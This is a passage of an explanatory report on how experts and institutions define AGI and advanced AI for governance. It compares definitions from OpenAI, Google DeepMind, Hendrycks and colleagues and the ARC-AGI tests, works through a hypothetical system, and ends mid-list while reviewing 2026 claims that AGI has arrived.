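# How experts define advanced AI and AGI for governance purposes

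## What is a definition of advanced AI for?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Experts disagree about how wide that range must be and which humans to use for the comparison. "Advanced AI" is a looser term for the most capable systems, present or expected. Both terms now appear in company charters, commercial contracts, forecasts and government strategies. AI companies together worth more than $1 trillion say they are racing toward AGI, according to Fortune (2026). Some computer scientists avoid the term because they consider it undefined and unmeasurable.

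How much the vagueness matters depends on what the definition is for. A company can use a loose definition to inspire recruits, but a court needs a precise one to decide whether a contract clause has taken effect.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud argued that factories able to copy themselves, or a military economy run entirely by AI, would let arsenals grow so fast that each side would fear falling behind and feel pressure to strike first. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in "essentially any phase of industrial or military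 operations", such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

The phrase appeared again a few years later, apparently independently. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on broadly capable AI and thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates the book to 2005 and learned of Gubrud's paper only afterwards. The editors had decided against "strong AI", partly because it made existing systems sound weak and partly because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

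The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the term AGI caught on among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that divided colleagues into those doing meaningful work and everyone else. Almost from the start, then, people used the term both to warn about weapons and to promote a research programme, and neither use required a test for whether a system was AGI.

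### The neighbouring terms

Writers often use AGI and several alternative terms interchangeably. The terms differ mainly in what you would have to examine to decide whether a system qualifies.

| Term | What it refers to | What an observer would check |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | A machine that can do roughly what people can do | Performance beside that of people, sometimes in real jobs |
| AGI | AI at or above human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks | Both breadth and level, with the bar in dispute |
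| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Quality and cost, task by task |
| Transformative AI | AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Effects on the economy and society |
| General-purpose AI | A model or system that can do many different tasks | Breadth alone |
| Frontier AI | Models at or near the highest capability of their time | Other current models, or the computing power used in training |
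| Superintelligence | AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field | Performance beside that of the best experts |

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms and sorts them into four groups. Essence-based definitions describe the form of the system, such as whether it is general or human-like, and include most definitions of AGI and superintelligence. Development-based definitions describe how the system might be developed, such as by scaling up today's methods or emulating a brain. Definitions based on sociotechnical change, such as those of transformative AI, describe its effect on society. Risk-based definitions specify critical capabilities, such as helping to design weapons or evading human control.

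A single term can fall into more than one group, so two people can use the same term and still disagree about what would count as evidence. The review lists about twenty wordings of AGI as a level of task performance and puts others, which are based on economic value, under societal impact. It lists one definition of "frontier model" based on training compute and another based on capability. It also gives three definitions of HLMI: the demanding one in the table, a much less demanding one based on the average adult's performance on economically relevant cognitive measures, and a loose one that covers everything from the next generation of systems up to AGI.

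### Four jobs in governance

The review distinguishes between definitions for building AI, for studying its effects and for regulating it. The governance uses are worth dividing further into naming a goal or danger, specifying what a forecast predicts, setting what a rule covers, and determining when a duty or right takes effect.

A definition can name a goal or a danger. Gubrud's definition named a danger. OpenAI's charter (from 2018, according to METR's overview of definitions, *AGI*) names a goal: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Outsiders can learn from such a definition what a company is trying to build. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* argues that this has democratic value even for people who doubt that AGI is feasible, since the public can then debate whether it wants the goal pursued at all. For this purpose, the definition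 needs to be intelligible but doesn't need a measurement procedure.

A forecasting survey needs a definition so that every respondent pictures the same event. The survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and when they could do every occupation better and more cheaply, which it called full automation of labour. The median answers were 2047 and 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, cites this 69-year gap as a sign of how sensitive forecasts are to definitions. It adds that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, because people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same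 data, still reach very different conclusions.

One use of a definition is to set the scope of a rule, so that a developer knows before it trains or releases a model whether the rule applies. One definition in the Institute's review covers foundation models (general-purpose models that others can adapt to many uses) trained with more than, for example, 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the arithmetic involved. A company can estimate that number in advance, and an inspector can check it afterwards. Under Jonas Schuett's criteria for legal definitions, which the review adopts, a term should be precise, understandable, practicable, flexible, and neither too broad nor too narrow. "AGI" does poorly on several of these criteria. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit all its definitions is "simply impossible".

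A definition can determine when a duty or a right takes effect. A deal between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on what happens if OpenAI achieves AGI, according to Briefly's *The Man Who Invented AGI*. Developers' safety frameworks similarly commit a company to particular safeguards once its models reach a stated threshold, though without using the term "AGI". This use requires a yes-or-no answer on a particular date and someone with the authority to give it.

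Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, focuses on who has the authority to define AGI, because whoever sets the operative definition also decides when a regulation or contractual right takes effect. A criterion set by a party that profits from one verdict may still be sound, but it isn't independent, much like a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. The paper tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five types of measurement, only the performance-based one supported the claim. Three did not, and the economic one was inconclusive for lack of evidence that machines were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, on sources from 2024 and 2025, so the results are illustrative rather than validated. They still show why rules that depend on a definition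 of AGI are hard to draft, since the choice of measure can determine whether a system qualifies before anyone examines it.

### Why one definition cannot do every job

OpenAI's charter definition of AGI works well enough as a statement of ambition, but using it to trigger obligations would invite a lawsuit, because two parties with money at stake would read it differently in good faith. "Most economically valuable work" could mean most occupations, most tasks or most wages, and it is unclear whether physical work counts.

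The definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sets a high and fairly clear threshold, which suits forecasting. But a safety rule that covered only HLMI developers would apply to nobody until machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people. Transformative AI would be an even worse threshold for such a rule, because observers may be able to recognise the transformation only after the systems have spread through the economy.

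Compute thresholds are useful for defining scope but poor for almost every other purpose. One can forecast when a model will pass 10^26 FLOP, but the date reveals little about what the model will be able to do. Compute thresholds also become outdated. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* cites the American export controls of the 1990s, which set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials had to revise it six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective.

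A definition of "frontier" AI pegged to the best existing models does not become outdated in that way, but it stops covering a model with dangerous abilities as soon as better models appear, even though the model's abilities have not changed.

The review uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where lawmakers regulate a proxy for what worries them and the two diverge. It gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s, which banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. Courts in many jurisdictions also give undefined terms their ordinary meaning, so "frontier AI" in a statute may not mean what specialists had in mind.

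### The term the International AI Safety Report uses

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park to give policymakers a shared account of the evidence. Its second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), covers "general-purpose AI", meaning models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks, as opposed to narrow AI built for one task or a few similar ones. The glossary defines AGI as a "hypothetical" system that equals or surpasses humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks, and frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI.

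The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that AGI lacks a universal definition and usually refers to a possible future system, whereas several existing models already count as general-purpose AI. Focusing on general-purpose AI is sensible for a body that reviews evidence, because researchers can test and monitor systems that exist. But the category is very wide. It includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules and is nothing like a general intelligence, but qualifies because scientists can adapt it to many tasks within that field. The report therefore narrows its focus to the most capable systems and the risks that arise at the frontier.

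### How researchers collect expert opinion

Claims about what experts think are based on expert elicitation, which means collecting expert judgement in a structured way, through questionnaires, interviews or repeated rounds of questions. The organisers first have to decide who counts as an expert.

In a purposive sample, researchers choose people for their knowledge, perhaps a few dozen from AI developers, universities and civil society. This brings in relevant experience, but the percentages describe only the participants, and a different group might have produced different ones. In a random sample, researchers draw names by chance from a list, such as everyone who published at a major AI conference, and can then generalise to the whole list. Some researchers instead survey everyone on the list. Either way, researchers have to choose the list, and people who publish machine-learning papers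 know how models work but may know little about labour markets or law.

A low response rate also makes survey results uncertain. If 15% of those invited reply and 60% of them agree with a statement, the organisers know that 9% of the invited group agrees. The true share could be anywhere from 9%, if all the non-respondents disagree, to 94%, if they all agree. Neither extreme is likely, but the usual margin of error does not account for non-response, so careful organisers compare respondents with non-respondents on characteristics such as seniority and country.

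Policy questionnaires mostly use agreement scales from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", often with a "don't know" option. Results depend on whether the analyst merges "somewhat" with "strongly" and whether the total includes the "don't knows". Respondents usually rate each proposal separately, so they can approve of fifty measures without saying which they would pay for first. They also tend to agree more with broadly worded proposals than with detailed ones.

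Interviews can uncover the reasons for experts' views, because a researcher can ask what someone means by "general" and follow up when the answer is vague. But thirty interviews cannot show how common a view is. A Delphi study tries to find out both. Experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, often with anonymous comments, and answer again over two or more rounds. Views usually converge, which may be because participants learned from one another, because they drifted toward the majority, or because dissenters stopped replying. A good study reports enough about each round for readers to judge which explanation is likely.

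The wording of the question matters as much as the choice of experts. If researchers ask experts to define AGI, they learn how much the definitions vary. If they supply a definition and ask when a system will meet it, the dates they get apply only to that definition. They can also ask what companies and governments should do. An expert who shares the psychologist Alison Gopnik's opinion that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan" can still strongly agree that developers should accept outside audits.

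Most surveys in this field gave respondents a definition or asked about policy. The researchers whose forecasts produced the 2047 median were using the survey's definition of HLMI, and nobody had asked them whether it matched what they meant by AGI.

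## Which definitions of AGI have experts proposed?

Almost every published definition of AGI compares machines with people, but they differ in what a machine would have to match. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, looks at economically valuable work. Researchers at Google DeepMind look at how many cognitive tasks a system can do and how well it does them. A group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, uses the mental abilities that psychologists test in people. François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, looks at how efficiently a system learns something new.

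These experts wrote their definitions unprompted and did not poll their colleagues first, so how often people quote a definition is a poor guide to how many researchers accept it.

### Economic value

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", but OpenAI has not kept to this wording. *The OpenAI Mission*, by two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, uses "automated systems" instead, which is a weaker requirement because a system such as a conveyor belt can be automated without being autonomous. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work.

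OpenAI's charter contains no test or measure for whether a system meets its definition of AGI, although one of the company's commitments depends on that definition. OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which someone would have to estimate without a test for what counts as success.

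Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed an economic test in which an AI system has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, consider this narrower than OpenAI's definition and worry that aiming purely for profit could make a system less safe. Profit is also weak evidence of generality. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, point out that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can generate billions of dollars.

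The main weakness of the economic approach is that a system's economic value depends on much besides the system itself. Morris and colleagues note that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price. Law or custom may also prevent a capable system from being used for a job. If a system must produce economic value in actual use to count as AGI, the same software could qualify in one country but not in another.

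*ARC-AGI Series*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, raises a more basic objection. It accepts the automation of valuable work as a useful goal but rejects it as a measure of intelligence, because developers can train a system to do a job without making it any better at learning new ones. OpenAI's charter can be defended on the grounds that it is about the effects of AI and does not offer a theory of intelligence. Chollet himself grants in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that task performance is the right measure when performing the task is all that anyone wants. A labour ministry worried about wages would want to know about task performance.

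OpenAI has also used other measures. Fortune (2024) described a five-step internal scale, with one step being AI that can do the work of an organisation. According to EconoTimes (2026), when OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it highlighted a result on Chollet's puzzles but gave none for GDPval, its own test of professional tasks.

### Levels of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so consciousness is irrelevant. It should cover both how many kinds of task a system can do and how well it does them. It should require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones. A system should qualify by demonstrating the ability, even if it is never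 deployed. The test tasks should resemble things people value in real life. Finally, the definition should set out levels of progress toward AGI, as engineers do for self-driving cars, rather than a single threshold.

The result is a grid with performance on one axis and generality on the other. Systems are either narrow (designed for a clearly bounded task or set of tasks) or general (able to do a wide range of non-physical tasks). Morris and colleagues chose the examples.

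| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | Name if general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | General non-AI, such as people doing tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | Emerging AGI |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Competent AGI |
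| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Expert AGI |
| 4: Exceptional ("Virtuoso" in earlier versions) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Exceptional AGI |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. To be Competent at writing English, for example, a system has to match the median person who is literate and fluent in English. A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some.

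Morris and colleagues use the grid to place other definitions of AGI. They put the definition in OpenAI's charter near Level 4. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that existing chatbots were already AGI, a view that corresponds to Level 1. Most older definitions are closest to Level 2. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore agree about what current systems can do and differ only over which level counts as AGI.

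Autonomy has a separate six-step scale. At the lowest step, a person does everything without AI. At the higher steps, AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert that leads while a person guides it, and finally an agent acting alone. Greater capability makes the higher steps possible, but the people deploying a system still choose the step. A hospital could restrict a Level 3 general system to answering doctors' questions, and DeepMind's researchers would still call it AGI. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, makes autonomy part of the definition.

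The weak point is the generality axis, because Morris and colleagues neither list the tasks nor set a pass mark. They require a system to reach a given level on "most" tasks, but they also expect the eventual share to be very high, though probably short of 100%. A system that reached the level on 70% of tasks would satisfy "most" but not "very high". They add that a critic can show that a system is not AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people typically can do and the system cannot, so disputes could continue indefinitely.

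They reply that choosing the tasks is too complex for one team and needs people from many organisations and disciplines. They want a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. They argue that the remaining failures would eventually be too specialised to matter in practice.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose five grades of generality, based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that Morris and colleagues treat generality as something a system either has or lacks. The grades would separate a system that can handle all office work from one that can handle only law and accounting, but someone would still have to write the list of tasks.

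### DeepMind's later versions

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) supply part of the missing test in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They divide human cognition into eight basic faculties (perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning) and two that combine them (problem solving and social cognition). Evaluators would give people and AI systems the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, then calculate the share of the human sample that each system outperforms in each faculty.

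The result is a profile that compares a system with a sample of people on ten faculties. A system that scores below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten would do at least as well as half the sample on each. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can run the whole procedure yet, because there are few good tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

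They also change the comparison group from skilled adults to a sample that would represent all adults with at least an upper secondary education, whether or not they have the skill a task requires. For drafting a contract, the median skilled adult is an average lawyer, but the median adult in the broader group has never drafted one. A system could therefore easily outperform the median adult in that group while still drafting contracts worse than an average lawyer.

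*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes AGI as roughly as intelligent as a single human, meaning that it matches median human performance on most cognitive tasks. The paper equates this with Competent AGI, which is not strictly correct because Competent AGI has to match the median *skilled* adult. Shane Legg, who suggested the term "AGI" to Goertzel, co-wrote all three DeepMind papers, so their differing definitions don't come from rival groups.

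Genewein and colleagues can use a loose definition of AGI because their subject is what comes after it. They treat intelligence as a continuum and use a theoretical measure from Legg and Marcus Hutter, which averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could in principle pose and gives simpler tasks more weight. Nobody can calculate that average, but they use it to discuss large differences in intelligence without setting an exact threshold.

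Genewein and colleagues are more careful to account for changes in human abilities, which affect every comparison between AI and humans. People with textbooks and computers can do more than people without them. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and using it. Their definition of AGI therefore uses the median individual of today. A superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. In the original grid, it only had to outperform every individual.

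### Psychological tests

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI system that equals or surpasses "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticizing current methods; and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory over decades by giving people many tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together. Scores that move together suggest a shared underlying ability. The makers of most major clinical intelligence tests now draw on the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt such tests to machines and divide 100 points equally among ten domains.

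| Domain (10 points each) | Parts and their points |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading comprehension 3, writing 3, English usage 3 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, understanding other minds 2, planning 1, adapting to unstated rules 1 |
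| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, vision 4, combining senses 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, meaning 3, exact wording or design 3 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding invented facts 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generating images and video 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 |
| Auditory processing | Speech sounds 1, speech recognition 4, voice 3, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 |
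| Speed | Ten simple skills, such as reading, reacting and moving a pointer, 1 each |

A grader gives full, partial or no credit for each part of a domain, then adds up the points across all domains. A system must score all 100 points to count as AGI. For example, a system would get 7 points in the reasoning domain if it earned 2 for deduction, 1 for planning, 2 for reasoning about other minds, 2 for half of induction and 0 for adapting to unstated rules.

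The framework describes tasks and gives examples rather than relying on a fixed set of questions. Graders can use the best tests available at the time and reword questions to catch a model that has merely seen the answers. Two graders may therefore arrive at different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and expect readers to examine the grading and judge whether it was reasonable.

Adding up the points creates a more serious problem. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, which is limited by its weakest part, but in a sum, high scores offset low ones. They acknowledge that a system could score 90% with a zero for long-term memory storage, a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten domain scores alongside the total. The sum still works for deciding whether a system is AGI, since a system can't reach 100% without full marks in every domain. But it misleads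 people who use it to track progress, because a score of 90% suggests the work is nearly finished when the last 10% may be the hardest to build.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are also a choice. They weight speed at simple tasks as heavily as all of mathematics. Burnell and colleagues leave processing speed out of their ten faculties and would measure it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They also object that earlier benchmarks, including those of Hendrycks and Chollet, cover too little of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people.

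That second complaint matters for the phrase "well-educated adult". Full marks represent someone who has mastered everything from calculus to musical judgement, and Hendrycks and colleagues explain that they mean more than a person with a degree. Many graduates would presumably score below 100, so the test sets a higher standard than the one-sentence definition suggests. Morris and colleagues warn that many psychological tests that work for people may not measure the same thing in a machine, and they want researchers to check each one before relying on it.

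### Learning efficiency

Chollet starts from an old division in AI research and sides with John McCarthy over Marvin Minsky. Minsky defined the field in 1968 by tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. McCarthy's view, in a later paraphrase, was that machines should handle tasks that they had never seen and that nobody had prepared them for.

Chollet argues that skill at chess is evidence of a general ability to learn in a person, but not in a program. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. A chess program's developers, however, may have written the strategy into the code or trained it on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. With unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, he argues, developers can "buy" any amount of skill without making the system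 better at handling the unfamiliar.

He therefore defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure has to allow for the system's priors (what it knew at the start), its experience of the task, and generalisation difficulty (how far the task departs from what it has already met). In simplified form:

intelligence = the average, over the tasks in scope, of (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

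Suppose two programs each start with 10 units of relevant knowledge and become equally good at the same new game, one after 10 units of experience and the other after 1,000. Adding knowledge and experience gives denominators of 20 and 1,010, so the faster learner scores about fifty times higher. A benchmark that measured only final skill would rate them the same.

In the full theory, these quantities are amounts of information, and no general method exists for computing them. Chollet's puzzles avoid this problem by limiting the examples they give and the prior knowledge they require. Each puzzle in the first set, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with one grid in each pair showing the result of changing the other. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that infants seem to have or acquire very early,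 about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry, and they don't use language or cultural symbols.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives a broader definition, the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, rules and goal. Scoring depends on the number of moves compared with a human baseline, which penalises blind trial and error. A system beats the benchmark if it is at least as efficient as people, on average, across private games it has never seen.

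Critics mainly object that the tests are too narrow for the definition. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition based so closely on one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker agrees that learning efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it.

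The benchmark's history gives the critics some support. AI systems struggled with ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, developers can now have a model invent puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, deliberately or not. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's code for turning numbers into colours, although its instructions mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four competition teams passed the 85% target on ARC-AGI-2, the harder second set, in December 2026. *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a model that has found a rule can reuse it in closely related problems, to try to find out what high scores on the original puzzles mean.

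So developers may have used extensive training to gain skill at puzzles that Chollet designed to prevent this. The foundation keeps building new tests because it sees the gap between AI and people as constantly changing. That is consistent with Chollet's original position. He did not present his definition as the only true one, and he wrote that general intelligence is a matter of degree within a chosen range of tasks. He therefore rejected Legg and Hutter's aim of measuring all intelligence on one absolute scale, and thought a comparison with humans was necessary. But a definition whose test keeps changing is hard to write into a contract or a law.

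### The choices hidden in a human comparison

"Human-level" sounds like a fixed point, but each of these definitions fixes it differently or leaves it open.

| Choice | OpenAI's charter | Levels of AGI | Hendrycks and colleagues | Chollet and ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which humans? | Not stated | Adults who have the skill | A highly proficient, well-educated adult | People new to the game |
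| Which tasks? | Economically valuable work | Cognitive tasks that people value, including learning | Tests in ten cognitive domains | Any skill a human can learn; in practice, abstract games |
| What share? | "Most" | "Most", with no figure | All | An average over private games |
| At what cost? | Not stated | Not stated | Speed counts, money does not | Moves count, computing does not |
| Does physical work count? | Not stated | Helps, but not necessary | No | Not in the tests |

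Even within one benchmark, whether a system matches human performance depends on which people it is compared with. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that humans can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but not every person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one game, three of 13 testers finished all nine levels, and the next best finished four. In another, nine of 13 finished. A system that matched the typical tester would fail some games that the best testers completed.

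The charter's definition doesn't mention cost. A machine that does a job slightly better than a person at a hundred times the price outperforms humans in the charter's sense, though no employer would buy it. This is one reason the forecasting surveys specify "more cheaply". ARC-AGI-3 counts only a model's moves, so the model can reason for any length of time between them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's run on the foundation's standard setup cost about $26,000.

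A further choice is how much help the machine may have. Developers run a model inside a "harness", software that passes it the task and manages its tools and notes. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. Memory can explain much of such gaps. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of letting an earlier model keep its previous reasoning and condense a long history.

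Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, since that is what people will use. They admit that this is a little like saying someone becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Testing the whole system is probably still the right choice for a safety rule, because any harm would come from the complete system, but it is less clear whether it is right for a theory of intelligence.

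Even experts who share a general outlook disagree about whether AGI must be able to do physical work. Marcus once proposed five tests for AGI, one of which was to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, yet he also signed the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which excludes motor skills. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more affordably than people. Because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, Morris and colleagues suspect that it did not mean the definition in its charter to include physical work, though a court might hesitate to interpret a contract on that basis.

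### An invented system under each definition

Deskhand, a hypothetical AI system, is excellent at most office work but cannot act in the physical world and forgets everything when a session ends. Suppose the economy has 1,000 kinds of task, 650 done at a desk and 350 physical. Deskhand outperforms the median skilled worker at 520 of the desk tasks, or 80% of them. Most of the other 130 require remembering earlier sessions.

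Whether Deskhand meets the definition in OpenAI's charter depends on what "most" refers to. By number of tasks, it passes with 520 out of 1,000, or 52%. By wages, it fails if desk tasks earn 60% of the total, spread evenly among them, because it then covers 80% of that 60%, or 48%. By whole occupations, it does far worse, because one task that needs memory is enough to keep a person in the job. If physical work does not count, it passes with 80%.

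With the 650 desk tasks as the benchmark, Deskhand's rating under Levels of AGI depends on the share of tasks it must pass, which Morris and colleagues left open. Deskhand reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on 80% of the tasks and, we assume here, the 90th percentile on 60%. It is therefore an Expert AGI if a simple majority is enough, but two levels lower, at Emerging, if the pass mark is 90%. It could fail under either pass mark if it must also learn new skills and retain them beyond a session.

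Hendrycks and colleagues' test gives a clearer answer. Suppose Deskhand gets the full 10 points each for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics; 9 each for reasoning and hearing; 8 each for working memory, retrieval and vision; 7 for speed; and 0 for memory storage. Its total is 79 out of 100, so it is not AGI. Even with full marks in every other domain, it would reach only 90 without memory storage. Its lack of a body does not lower its score.

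Suppose that people need 100 moves to finish a typical new game in ARC-AGI-3 and Deskhand needs 95. Deskhand would beat the benchmark, because each game ends before its forgetfulness matters. It still would not meet the definition behind the benchmark, because people can learn a language or a trade over months and Deskhand would start over every morning. Read literally, "any skill a human can" learn also includes physical skills such as carpentry.

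Suppose Deskhand gains a lasting memory, with no other changes, and can now do 100 of the 130 desk tasks it used to fail. It then handles 620 of 650 tasks, about 95%, which makes it a Competent AGI even with a pass mark of 90%. Its share of wages rises to about 57%, so it meets the charter on that reading too. With full marks for memory storage, its score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition rises to 89, which still doesn't qualify it as AGI.

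## Does any system already meet these definitions?

Some existing systems meet the loosest definitions of AGI, but no published result shows that any system meets the strictest ones. The question became a public argument in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and two executives announced that AGI was here.

### What Brockman and Huang said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the GPT-6 Astra launch briefing on 3 September by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission-level or spiritual concept, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？*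 (2026). Before the launch, he had agreed in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled.

Three days after the briefing, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra and promised 400,000 more GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. TechSpot (2026) noted that it was Huang's second such declaration of the year. For the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw.

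The AGI Society, which has a research conference and journal, noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Both profit if customers believe them. That doesn't make them wrong, but nobody can check their claims without a criterion. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

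### The argument in Nature

Seven months earlier, four academics at the University of California San Diego had also argued, in a Comment in the journal Nature, that current language models already have general intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). Erika Johnson, writing for the university, explains that they require breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those domains). They do not require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of thinking or a body. They point out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that nobody thought him less intelligent for it.

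Instead of a single test, they use three tiers of evidence:

- The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what the Turing test checks. In a study from March 2025, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.
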